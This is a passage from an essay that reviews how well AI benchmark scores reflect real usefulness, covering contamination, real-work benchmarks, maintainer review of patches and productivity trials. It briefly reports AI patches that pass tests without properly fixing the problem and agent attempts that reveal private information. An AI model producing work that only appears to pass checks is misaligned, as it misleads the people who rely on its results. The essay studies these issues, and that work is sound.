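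Broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise in scores. An increase from 23.3% to 80.3% means about 417 more tasks solved. Even if these included all 249 broken tasks, the other 168 would have no known fault, and they account for 23 percentage points of the 57-point gain. Those 23 points could still come partly from training on similar tasks.

Broken tasks have little effect on a ranking of weak and strong models, since a task that every model fails lowers every score equally. They matter much more when comparing the leading models. Once several models can solve nearly all the sound tasks, most of the remaining differences in their scores come from tasks where success depends on guessing or already knowing what the test's author had in mind.

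### Memorised answers

A model trained on the original Pylint repair has an advantage because it can reproduce the function's name. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description does not explicitly ask for. During the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter might have been introduced around Django 4.1, which was correct.

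OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details that they could only know from training. All three models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) had memorised some tasks. Gemini reproduced a task's description and repair word for word when given only its identification code. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training. But OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorised, so we can't tell how many points memorisation added to each score.

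Another way to look for contamination is to write new tasks of the same kind. With GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on newly written questions, according to Bean and colleagues. Mercor has done something similar for GDPval, a set of office tasks that OpenAI commissioned from professionals. Mercor lists these scores for the five leading models on its extended version:

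| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 scored lowest of the five models on the public tasks and highest on the extended version. Its score fell 13 points, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell 27. Mercor's new tasks may be harder, which would lower every score even without contamination, but greater difficulty does not obviously explain such an uneven drop. Developers may have trained some models more heavily on work that resembles the public tasks.

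Mercor has a commercial interest in this result. It sells evaluations and training data to AI companies, as its chief executive describes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), and a gap between public and private tests helps advertise private ones.

### Most kinds of work have no test

Many jobs have no benchmark score at all. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A language model tagged each benchmark question with the O*NET tasks it matched. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five questions match it.

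By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics, where 29 of 36 occupations have a covered task, and much worse among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89) and in education (9 of 62). Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Some of that work is physical, so tests of software agents would never include it.

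Benchmarks also cover office work unevenly. Mercor found that they heavily cover the tasks AI could help lawyers with, but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose jobs are similarly exposed to AI. A court that wants to know how well a model would handle its clerks' work has to extrapolate from tests of other work.

The 90% figure is probably too high, because Mercor left out many benchmarks. It chose only agent benchmarks that leading models had not mastered, required most of them to have at least 25 public tasks, and capped the number for each family of jobs so that programming would not dominate. Mercor calls the results provisional. *AI Agents for Human Work*, the project whose tagging method Mercor followed, similarly found that agent benchmarks concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

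O*NET's catalogue of job tasks is also incomplete. Stanford researchers interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks missing from it, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). A benchmark could therefore cover every task O*NET lists for a job and still miss part of what people in that job do.

### Benchmarks built from real work

Several recent benchmarks try to close the gap between benchmarks and real work by using tasks from real jobs. Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI compared three of them, GDPval, Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, in February 2026. Agents' Last Exam followed in June and ShellBench in November. ShellBench is only loosely related, since its tasks are personal errands rather than paid work.

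| Benchmark | Tasks | Time a person needs | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours on average | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours on average | Experts compare the result with the freelancer's | 4% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 1–2 hours on average | A model checks a list of required facts | 30% (February 2026), 75.5% (autumn 2026, revised version) |
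| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 tasks in 55 fields | Days or weeks | Code checks the result against an expert's | About 25% (July 2026) |
| ShellBench | 100 personal errands | Not given | A model checks a list of criteria; code checks 10 tasks | 62.5% (November 2026) |

For GDPval, OpenAI picked occupations with a lot of digital work from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts in each occupation wrote 30 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or answering a letter about a government savings plan. Expert judges then compare a professional's version with the model's and choose the better one or call it a tie. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that GPT-5.2 Pro had the best result, winning or tying 74% of the comparisons.

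Later GDPval figures come from Mercor and cover only the 220 public tasks. The highest score on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard is 79.9%, but Mercor's comparison of GDPval with its extended version lists Grok 4.6 at 86.0% on the original tasks. Since the two pages differ by six points, it is worth checking how a GDPval score was produced before comparing it with another.

Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses old projects from the freelancing website Upwork, for which clients had paid about $600 on average. In one of them, the freelancer had to build a 3D model of a set of earbuds from photographs and animate five of its features. Three judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The top score of 4%, by Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February and is little evidence of how well newer models would do.

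Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark places the model in one of 33 simulated workplaces full of documents. *APEX-Agents* (2026) explains that investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks using each workplace's files. One task asks whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folders also contain documents about an unrelated client and privacy laws elsewhere. By autumn, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page listed Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 first, at 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points. Mercor had revised the benchmark by then, so the rise from 30% may partly reflect changes to the test.

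For *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the most ambitious of the five, Sun, Han and colleagues asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, and kept about 90% of the tasks private to limit contamination. A typical task is to place footage of a running cheetah convincingly in a video of a different race. The best set-up in the paper, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored below 50% on the easiest tier and below 10% on the hardest. It scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. By late July, agents could complete about one task in four overall, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026).

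For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) grouped more than 10 million requests made to personal AI assistants and had developers turn common types into 100 tasks. Each task comes with a messy set of files, a median of 188, including outdated records and sometimes phishing emails. The team ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, for 53,100 attempts in all. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.5%.

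### Why one model scores 75.5% on one test and 37.9% on another

Sonnet 5.5 leads the APEX-Agents table with 75.5%, but it scored 37.9% on ShellBench and came ninth out of 12. Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents and 47.0% on ShellBench. Part of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from reasoning effort, since the APEX-Agents results use the maximum setting and the ShellBench figures average over lower ones. The tasks and the grading probably explain most of it.

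Task length explains less of the difference in scores than one might expect. In February, the best models did far better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on the one- to two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents. GDPval provides exactly the files the model needs, while in APEX-Agents the model must find the right documents among many irrelevant ones. The makers of APEX-Agents also used language models to help make the tasks harder. The low scores on Remote Labor Index have more to do with media and software. Many projects call for video, sound or 3D design, and Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop does not run on the Linux machines that some of the agents used, so those agents had to use weaker programs. Better software and a longer time limit did not help much, and Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

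The pass mark differs even more. GDPval counts a success whenever the judge likes the model's work at least as much as the professional's. If the two were equally good on average and judges called 14% of comparisons a tie, as they did for GPT-5.2 Pro, the model would win 43% and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74% therefore means that it did better than the professionals overall, but not that a client would have accepted 74% of its work. Counting ties also changes how models compare. GPT-5.2 Pro led another version of GPT-5.2 by ten points on wins alone (60% to 50%) but by only three with ties included (74% to 71%).

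ShellBench gives no partial credit. A typical task has seven or eight criteria, and a model that misses any of them fails. If a model met each of eight criteria 94% of the time, independently, it would pass only 61% of tasks (0.94⁸). In one task, the model must choose a restaurant that everyone at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that determined the choice. Koc and colleagues report that 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name all the required files. The score for this task is 28.6%, although 98% of the answers would have been good enough for a user who only wanted a restaurant.

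Strict grading also catches failures that matter a great deal to users but that a check for correctness alone would miss. In *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, Faisal (2026) reports that 2,589 of the 26,151 attempts that met every criterion for correctness broke a safety rule, for example by revealing private information.

Faisal also reports that when GPT-6 Astra tried each task three times, it succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, those figures would be about 95% and 24%. So the model can do some tasks quite dependably and nearly always fails others. A user who can recognise a good answer gains something from trying again, but less than you would expect from the single-attempt score.

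The harness made little difference to the average ShellBench score, which ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across the five harnesses, compared with 18.8% to 62.5% across models. By contrast, in the early days of SWE-bench, the harness could matter more than the model. The harness can still determine which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the Claude Code harness but 4.7 points lower in Codex.

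It is hard to know whether any of these scores is high or low without a human score for comparison. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to attempt simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. On the full benchmark, Opus 5 scores 54.5%. Junior accountants would probably score lower than that, even though a manager might read 54.5% as barely competent. The exact human average is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 people and four tasks.

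Benchmark makers also choose how hard their tests are. Once leading models have mastered a test, it no longer shows which is better, so its makers revise it or others replace it with a harder one. The level of a score therefore depends partly on when the makers wrote the tasks and which ones they discarded, and it cannot be used to estimate how much of a profession's work a model can do.

### Usefulness without full automation

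Brand and Burnham expected progress on GDPval, Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to correlate with real usefulness, but did not think high scores would mean AI could take over whole jobs. In all three tests, the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result, whereas office workers find out what a client really wants, ask questions, respond to feedback and keep the company's policies in mind. Brand and Burnham predicted that these workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already did.

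Sun and colleagues argue that agents which pass Agents' Last Exam would be able to perform professional workflows well enough for real industrial adoption. Their tasks are closer to complete projects, but they admitted only tasks with results that a program can check. They rejected "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no checkable answer, and preferred the task of reproducing an existing game. A games company mostly needs new games, and it has no reference copy to compare them with, so somebody must still judge whether the work is good.

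Scores since February fit the second half of Brand and Burnham's argument fairly well. The best score on APEX-Agents more than doubled, yet agents still failed about three-quarters of Agents' Last Exam in July, and in November the best model succeeded on all three attempts at fewer than half of the ShellBench tasks. Success on contained professional tasks clearly did not bring equal success on longer or messier ones. This support is weaker than it looks, because in all of these tests an agent works alone, and none measures whether a firm could do without its analysts.

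The claim about usefulness is harder to check. Brand and Burnham did not say how much more useful a model should become when its score rises from 30% to 75%, and later benchmark scores cannot be used to work that out. Barton notes that AI seems to be adding little, if anything, to US productivity growth while scores rise sharply, but national statistics are a weak test of benefits to individual workers. A better check is what professionals do with a model's work when they are free to reject it.

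## Would people accept work that passed the test?

SWE-bench counts a patch as a success if it passes hidden tests, but a real project adopts a patch only when a maintainer accepts it. In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*.

### METR's review of patches that passed

METR used patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's test runs. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (software testing). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks, and the models passed those tasks about as often as they passed the full set.

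The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects from before the original repairs. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. They ignored whether a patch included new tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any.

Maintainers can be inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34% ÷ 68% = 50%, meaning that they accept its patches half as often as the previously merged human ones.

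On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or about 33% after the adjustment. So maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

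The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too large, but there would still be a gap with any plausible baseline.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit gives some reason to doubt this, since it found many tests that reject correct patches. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues. Correcting for errors at that rate hardly changed the results.

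### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not fix the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor (for instance, too long or not in the project's style). The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also wrote more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.
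- Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer failed the tests and more failed only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 wrote much poorer code than the Anthropic models.

An acceptance rate can therefore stay flat while the patches become more useful. A developer can tidy a working patch quite quickly, but may have to start again if the patch fixes the wrong thing. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any patch that passed the tests and that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

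### Is acceptance rising more slowly than the scores?

METR fitted straight lines to the results by release date and found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. The standard error was 5.5, so a 95% interval runs from about -1 to 20 points. The estimate also depends heavily on which models and projects are in the sample (standard errors in brackets):

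| Sample | Gap in level (points) | How much more slowly acceptance rose (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models and three projects | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | -12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The second row includes only the models that led the benchmark when they came out, and its difference in trend is much smaller than the standard error. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the score. The gap in level appears in every row, but the slower trend in acceptance does not, and METR considers the evidence for that trend weak.

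The essay *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a stronger conclusion from the same data. It argues that models' programming ability had not improved for over a year, because a flat line predicts the merge rates better than METR's rising one. But the typical prediction error is about 10 points for the flat line and 11 for the rising one, and a difference that small across only five models is far too little evidence that progress had stopped.

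### What the limits mean for newer agents

Each model in METR's study had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after feedback. The reviewers also lacked the automated checks that projects normally run on a new patch. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and project standards, so it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

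The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models may write better code. Subtracting 24 points from a current model's score is therefore a poor way to estimate its acceptance rate. Even with the same model, an agent that can run a project's checks and respond to a review would probably have more of its work accepted than METR found.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), a smaller study of harder tasks, found a larger gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues that had taken the maintainers of two large projects an average of 1.3 hours each. The original fixes averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The model's patches passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged none ready to merge.

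Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the true acceptance rate among passing patches could have been as high as about 50%. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. If that rough estimate is right, a developer could save time by starting from these patches even if none was acceptable as it stood.

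### Agent-written pull requests in live projects

Agents also submit pull requests to working projects, where the decision to merge has consequences. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) presents AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests by five agents. It compares agents with people in projects that at least 500 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked.

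| Author | Accepted, share of all | Accepted, share of those closed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 54% |

Li and colleagues report the rates in the first column, and contrast the agents' rates with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The accepted and rejected shares do not add up to 100%, presumably because some pull requests were still open when collection ended in June 2025, five weeks after Codex came out. The second column excludes pull requests that were neither accepted nor rejected. With those excluded, Codex's acceptance rate is much closer to the human rate, and Cursor's rises above Claude Code's.

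Both columns measure something different from a benchmark score. On SWE-bench, every model attempts the same tasks and every failure lowers its score, whereas developers on a live project choose which tasks to give an agent. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests but 7.8% of people's, and maintainers accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes. Developers can also discard a bad patch before anyone else sees it, so it never enters the statistics.

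Developers also revise the output. In a study of 567 Claude Code pull requests from 157 projects, maintainers merged 83.8%, but only 54.9% of those went in without further changes, so about 46% of the total were accepted as first submitted, according to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026). The rejection rate in AIDev for bug fixes, the closest match to SWE-bench's tasks, was 46.41%, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

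Many rejections have little to do with the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by agents for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were rejected because of duplication, inactivity or other workflow problems, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. For Devin, one of the agents, clear failures made up 24% of rejections. Of 364 merged pull requests, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or corrections.

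Acceptance also varies greatly between projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes that agents proposed to make software faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the changes they ruled on, but the rate ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the project had merged agents' earlier work. Adding tests did not raise the chance of acceptance.

A merge also doesn't guarantee that the code does what its description promises. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 of the merged changes, 18 delivered the promised improvement, three fell short, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Only six of the 23 rejected changes that they managed to run delivered the promised improvement, which suggests that maintainers' decisions carry some information about quality.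 However, the checks on the rejected changes were cruder, so the two success rates are only loosely comparable.

### Models from 2026

No one seems to have repeated METR's blind review with 2026 models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and listed what a patch would need before they would merge it. Programs and language models then check each patch against the list. A patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and the others earn points for meeting further quality criteria.

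One task was to write a new function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so the code would pass a test of behaviour. But if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the first line would go to the new place and the rest to the old one. The maintainer counts this as a reason not to merge the code.

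Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks in June and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. These scores are not acceptance rates, because Cognition chose difficult tasks and no maintainer looks at the individual patches. The share of mergeable patches is also at least as high as the score, since patches that meet every essential requirement can still lose points for quality. The scores do show that leading models often miss requirements that maintainers consider essential, at least on hard tasks.

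In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers on live projects and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from -1.4 to 4.3.

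That interval is wide relative to the room for improvement, because the Fable 5 users were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests before the model came out. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 fails about a third fewer tasks than Opus 4.8 (20.0% against 30.8%). If it had also cut unmerged pull requests by a third, the merge rate would have risen by about 2.6 points, well within Hua's interval. So we can't tell from the interruption whether the benchmark gain carried over.

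Hua also examined five upgrades that raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by between 5 and 18 points. Among 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by -0.9 points (-1.9 to 0.2). This is stronger evidence against a large gain in merge rates, although developers chose when to switch. But in a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the first analysis, 95% of those merged had been merged by their own authors, typically within half an hour. Hua's merge rate therefore mostly reflects whether developers kept their own agents' work, which is a much easier standard to meet than persuading a maintainer who doesn't know where the patch came from.

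### Whether the order of models carries over

METR's appendix allows a rough comparison of rankings, though METR did not set out to test them. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
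| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. The rank correlation is about 0.46, but five models are too few for that to mean much. METR also warns that the horizons are unstable because SWE-bench has few long tasks. Acceptance rates in live projects are no better for this comparison, because they depend on which tasks and projects each agent receives as well as on the quality of its code.

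For models up to late 2025, SWE-bench Verified substantially overstated how many first attempts a maintainer would merge. Whether higher-scoring models write more acceptable code is largely untested and still uncertain, because METR's trend is based on five models and the developers in Hua's study were already merging nearly everything. Settling this would take a blind review of patches from many current models on the same tasks.

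## Experiments in which people work with stronger and weaker models

Maintainers accept a patch based on the code, so acceptance doesn't measure how much a model helped the person who submitted it. The most direct way to measure that help is to randomly assign people different models and compare what they produce. Random assignment spreads skilled people and easy tasks fairly evenly across the models, so if people with the stronger model finish sooner, the model is the likely reason. Researchers can then compare the difference in people's results with the difference in the models' scores.

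A trial that compares people using one AI model with people using none can't show how much a higher benchmark score would help. If people work 20% faster with the model than without it, they might work 21% or 40% faster with one that scores ten points higher.

### Programmers and translators

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to finish as many short tasks as they could. A control group worked without AI, and everyone else used one of seven models, either in a chat window or as autocomplete. The models had very different scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of small programming problems.

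People mostly worked faster with higher-scoring models, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the smaller CodeLlama-7b, and people using it took 22.8% less time per task (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users saved only another 8.3% (-11.2% to 24.6%). The team added GPT-4o later, without random assignment, and found no significant difference in speed between its users and those of GPT-3.5.

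Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, further gains on a benchmark may have little practical use. Their data fit that idea but can't establish it, because each model had only about 25 to 35 users and the interval for the step to GPT-3.5 includes time savings as large as those from the step before. The savings also couldn't have kept growing in proportion to the score. If a score 19% higher saves 22.8% of the time, a score 85% higher would have to save 102%.

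AI seemed to help least on the tasks taken from the benchmark, HumanEval. With AI, people spent 26.3% less time reshaping data and 17.1% less editing existing code, but 11.4% more on the HumanEval algorithm problems. In the experiment, the model received only what the programmer typed into the chat or the editor, rather than the whole problem as it does on the benchmark.

The share of suggestions that programmers accepted was a poor measure of how much a model helped them. They accepted 9% of CodeLlama-7b's autocomplete suggestions and 5% of CodeLlama-34b's, but worked faster with CodeLlama-34b.

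*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found a steadier relation. Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no AI, and compared the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each one, instead of by benchmark score. For each tenfold increase in compute, the translators took 12.3% less time, and expert graders rated their work 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. Stronger models saved more time for translators who had been slow on an unaided test task (21.1%) than for those who had been fast (4.9%).

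### Consultants, analysts and managers

A year later, Merali (2025) used the same design in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included evaluating vendor contracts and analysing the results of an A/B test. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work, or $30 if an expert graded it at least 5 out of 7.

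Merali's main result is that each year of model progress, measured by release date, cut task time by 8%. But Merali included the control group in the trend line, counting "no AI" as a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If every model saved people 10% of their time, whatever its age, the line would still slope downwards, because the workers without AI would sit at its start with longer times. At least part of the 8% may therefore come from having AI at all, rather than from having a newer model.

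The estimate for training compute avoids this problem because it leaves out the control group. Merali estimates a 6.3% saving for each tenfold increase in compute, but with 316 observations the 95% interval runs from about a 16% saving to a 6% increase. Merali also attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms. The 44% is the remainder after subtracting the compute estimate from the 8% trend, so it is affected by the weaknesses of both estimates.

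One reason for such wide intervals is that people work with AI in very different ways. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) looked at travel plans that people had made with AI agents. Among plans with the top quality rating, some had taken about 70 times as much reading and writing as others.

Merali also separated analytical tasks from those that needed other tools, such as making a Gantt chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Access to a model raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tool tasks. These figures compare AI with no AI, so they don't show how much a stronger model adds. Task time fell by 10.7% on analytical tasks and 4.8% on tool tasks for each year later that a model was released. After Merali adjusted for workers' backgrounds, however, the two rates were nearly the same, at about 10.5% and 9.6%, and the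 rate for tool tasks was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Participants used the models through a text-only chat window, so no model could fill in a spreadsheet or send an email. Many agents can now do both, so the small gain on tool tasks probably does not apply to them. The tasks were also short, and a stronger model might help more, or less, on projects that last for days.

Merali extrapolates the 8% trend to forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and the average productivity gain on those tasks (175%). The 175% combines an 81% gain from the models in the experiment with five years of improvement at 8% a year. Without the yearly improvement, the formula gives about 9%, so more than half of the forecast depends on the uncertain trend.

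The 81% is also too high because it is the gain in earnings per minute divided by $0.69, a regression constant that describes only one reference task. The control group as a whole averaged $0.98 a minute, which makes the gain between 50% and 57%.

### Why better answers did not become better work

The experiment's result on quality is more informative than its result on speed. Merali had 11 of the models do the analytical tasks on their own and graded 109 of their answers by the same standard as the workers' submissions, in effect creating a benchmark from the workers' tasks.

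| | Grade of the model's own answer (out of 7) | Grade of a worker using the model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 3.5 |
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5 to 6 | About 4.3 |

The models' own grades rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The grades of the workers using them did not rise (-0.03 points, with a 95% interval from -0.33 to 0.27). The difference between these slopes is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is less certain than the interval suggests, because everyone who used the same model was affected by that model's quirks.

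On average, workers handed in better work than the weaker models produced alone, but worse work than the strongest models did. This cost them money, since submitting the model's answer unchanged would have earned the $15 bonus if it was graded 5 or 6. Perhaps they couldn't tell how good the model's answer was, or never got the model to produce it. Some may also have made little use of the model. In the translation experiment, quality did rise with compute, possibly because a translator can paste in the whole text and get back a complete draft.

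In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recorded people's conversations with models, which makes it possible to see where good answers get lost. They recruited 650 people for their main study and randomly assigned each to use either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Participants used the model to answer questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Each model also answered each of the same questions 50 times on its own.

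On its own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. People using GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people using Llama, and only 5 points more accurate when they had to try each question themselves before asking the model. GPT-4o's users therefore gained between a fifth and just over a third of its benchmark advantage.

The gap narrowed partly because people noticed and corrected some of Llama's mistakes. GPT-4o's users often failed to get answers that the model was able to give. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of them, the user didn't start by asking the question as written. People often asked something related but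 ambiguous, for instance by leaving out information needed to solve a maths problem.

Only 34% of the conversations fit the assumption behind benchmarks that the user asks the full question and submits the model's answer. Across individual questions, a model's accuracy on its own had a correlation of only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. If users had matched the model's accuracy, the correlation would have been around 0.9.

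How people use a model might matter more than which model they have, but the evidence for this is thin. In Ming's (2026) pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, 42 people forecast real events with help from one of four models. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with the model, and their forecasts were more accurate than any model's alone. Another nine used the model to check a guess they had already made, and did worse than people without AI. But Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards and does not report how accurate they were with each model, so the study can't show whether a higher-scoring model would have helped them more. The title's claim about benchmarks rests mainly on the people's own scores in reasoning tests, which did not predict how well they forecast with AI.

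### Medical advice for the public

A much larger loss occurred in a medical trial led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*) worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine facing the situation at home, name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they liked, such as a web search.

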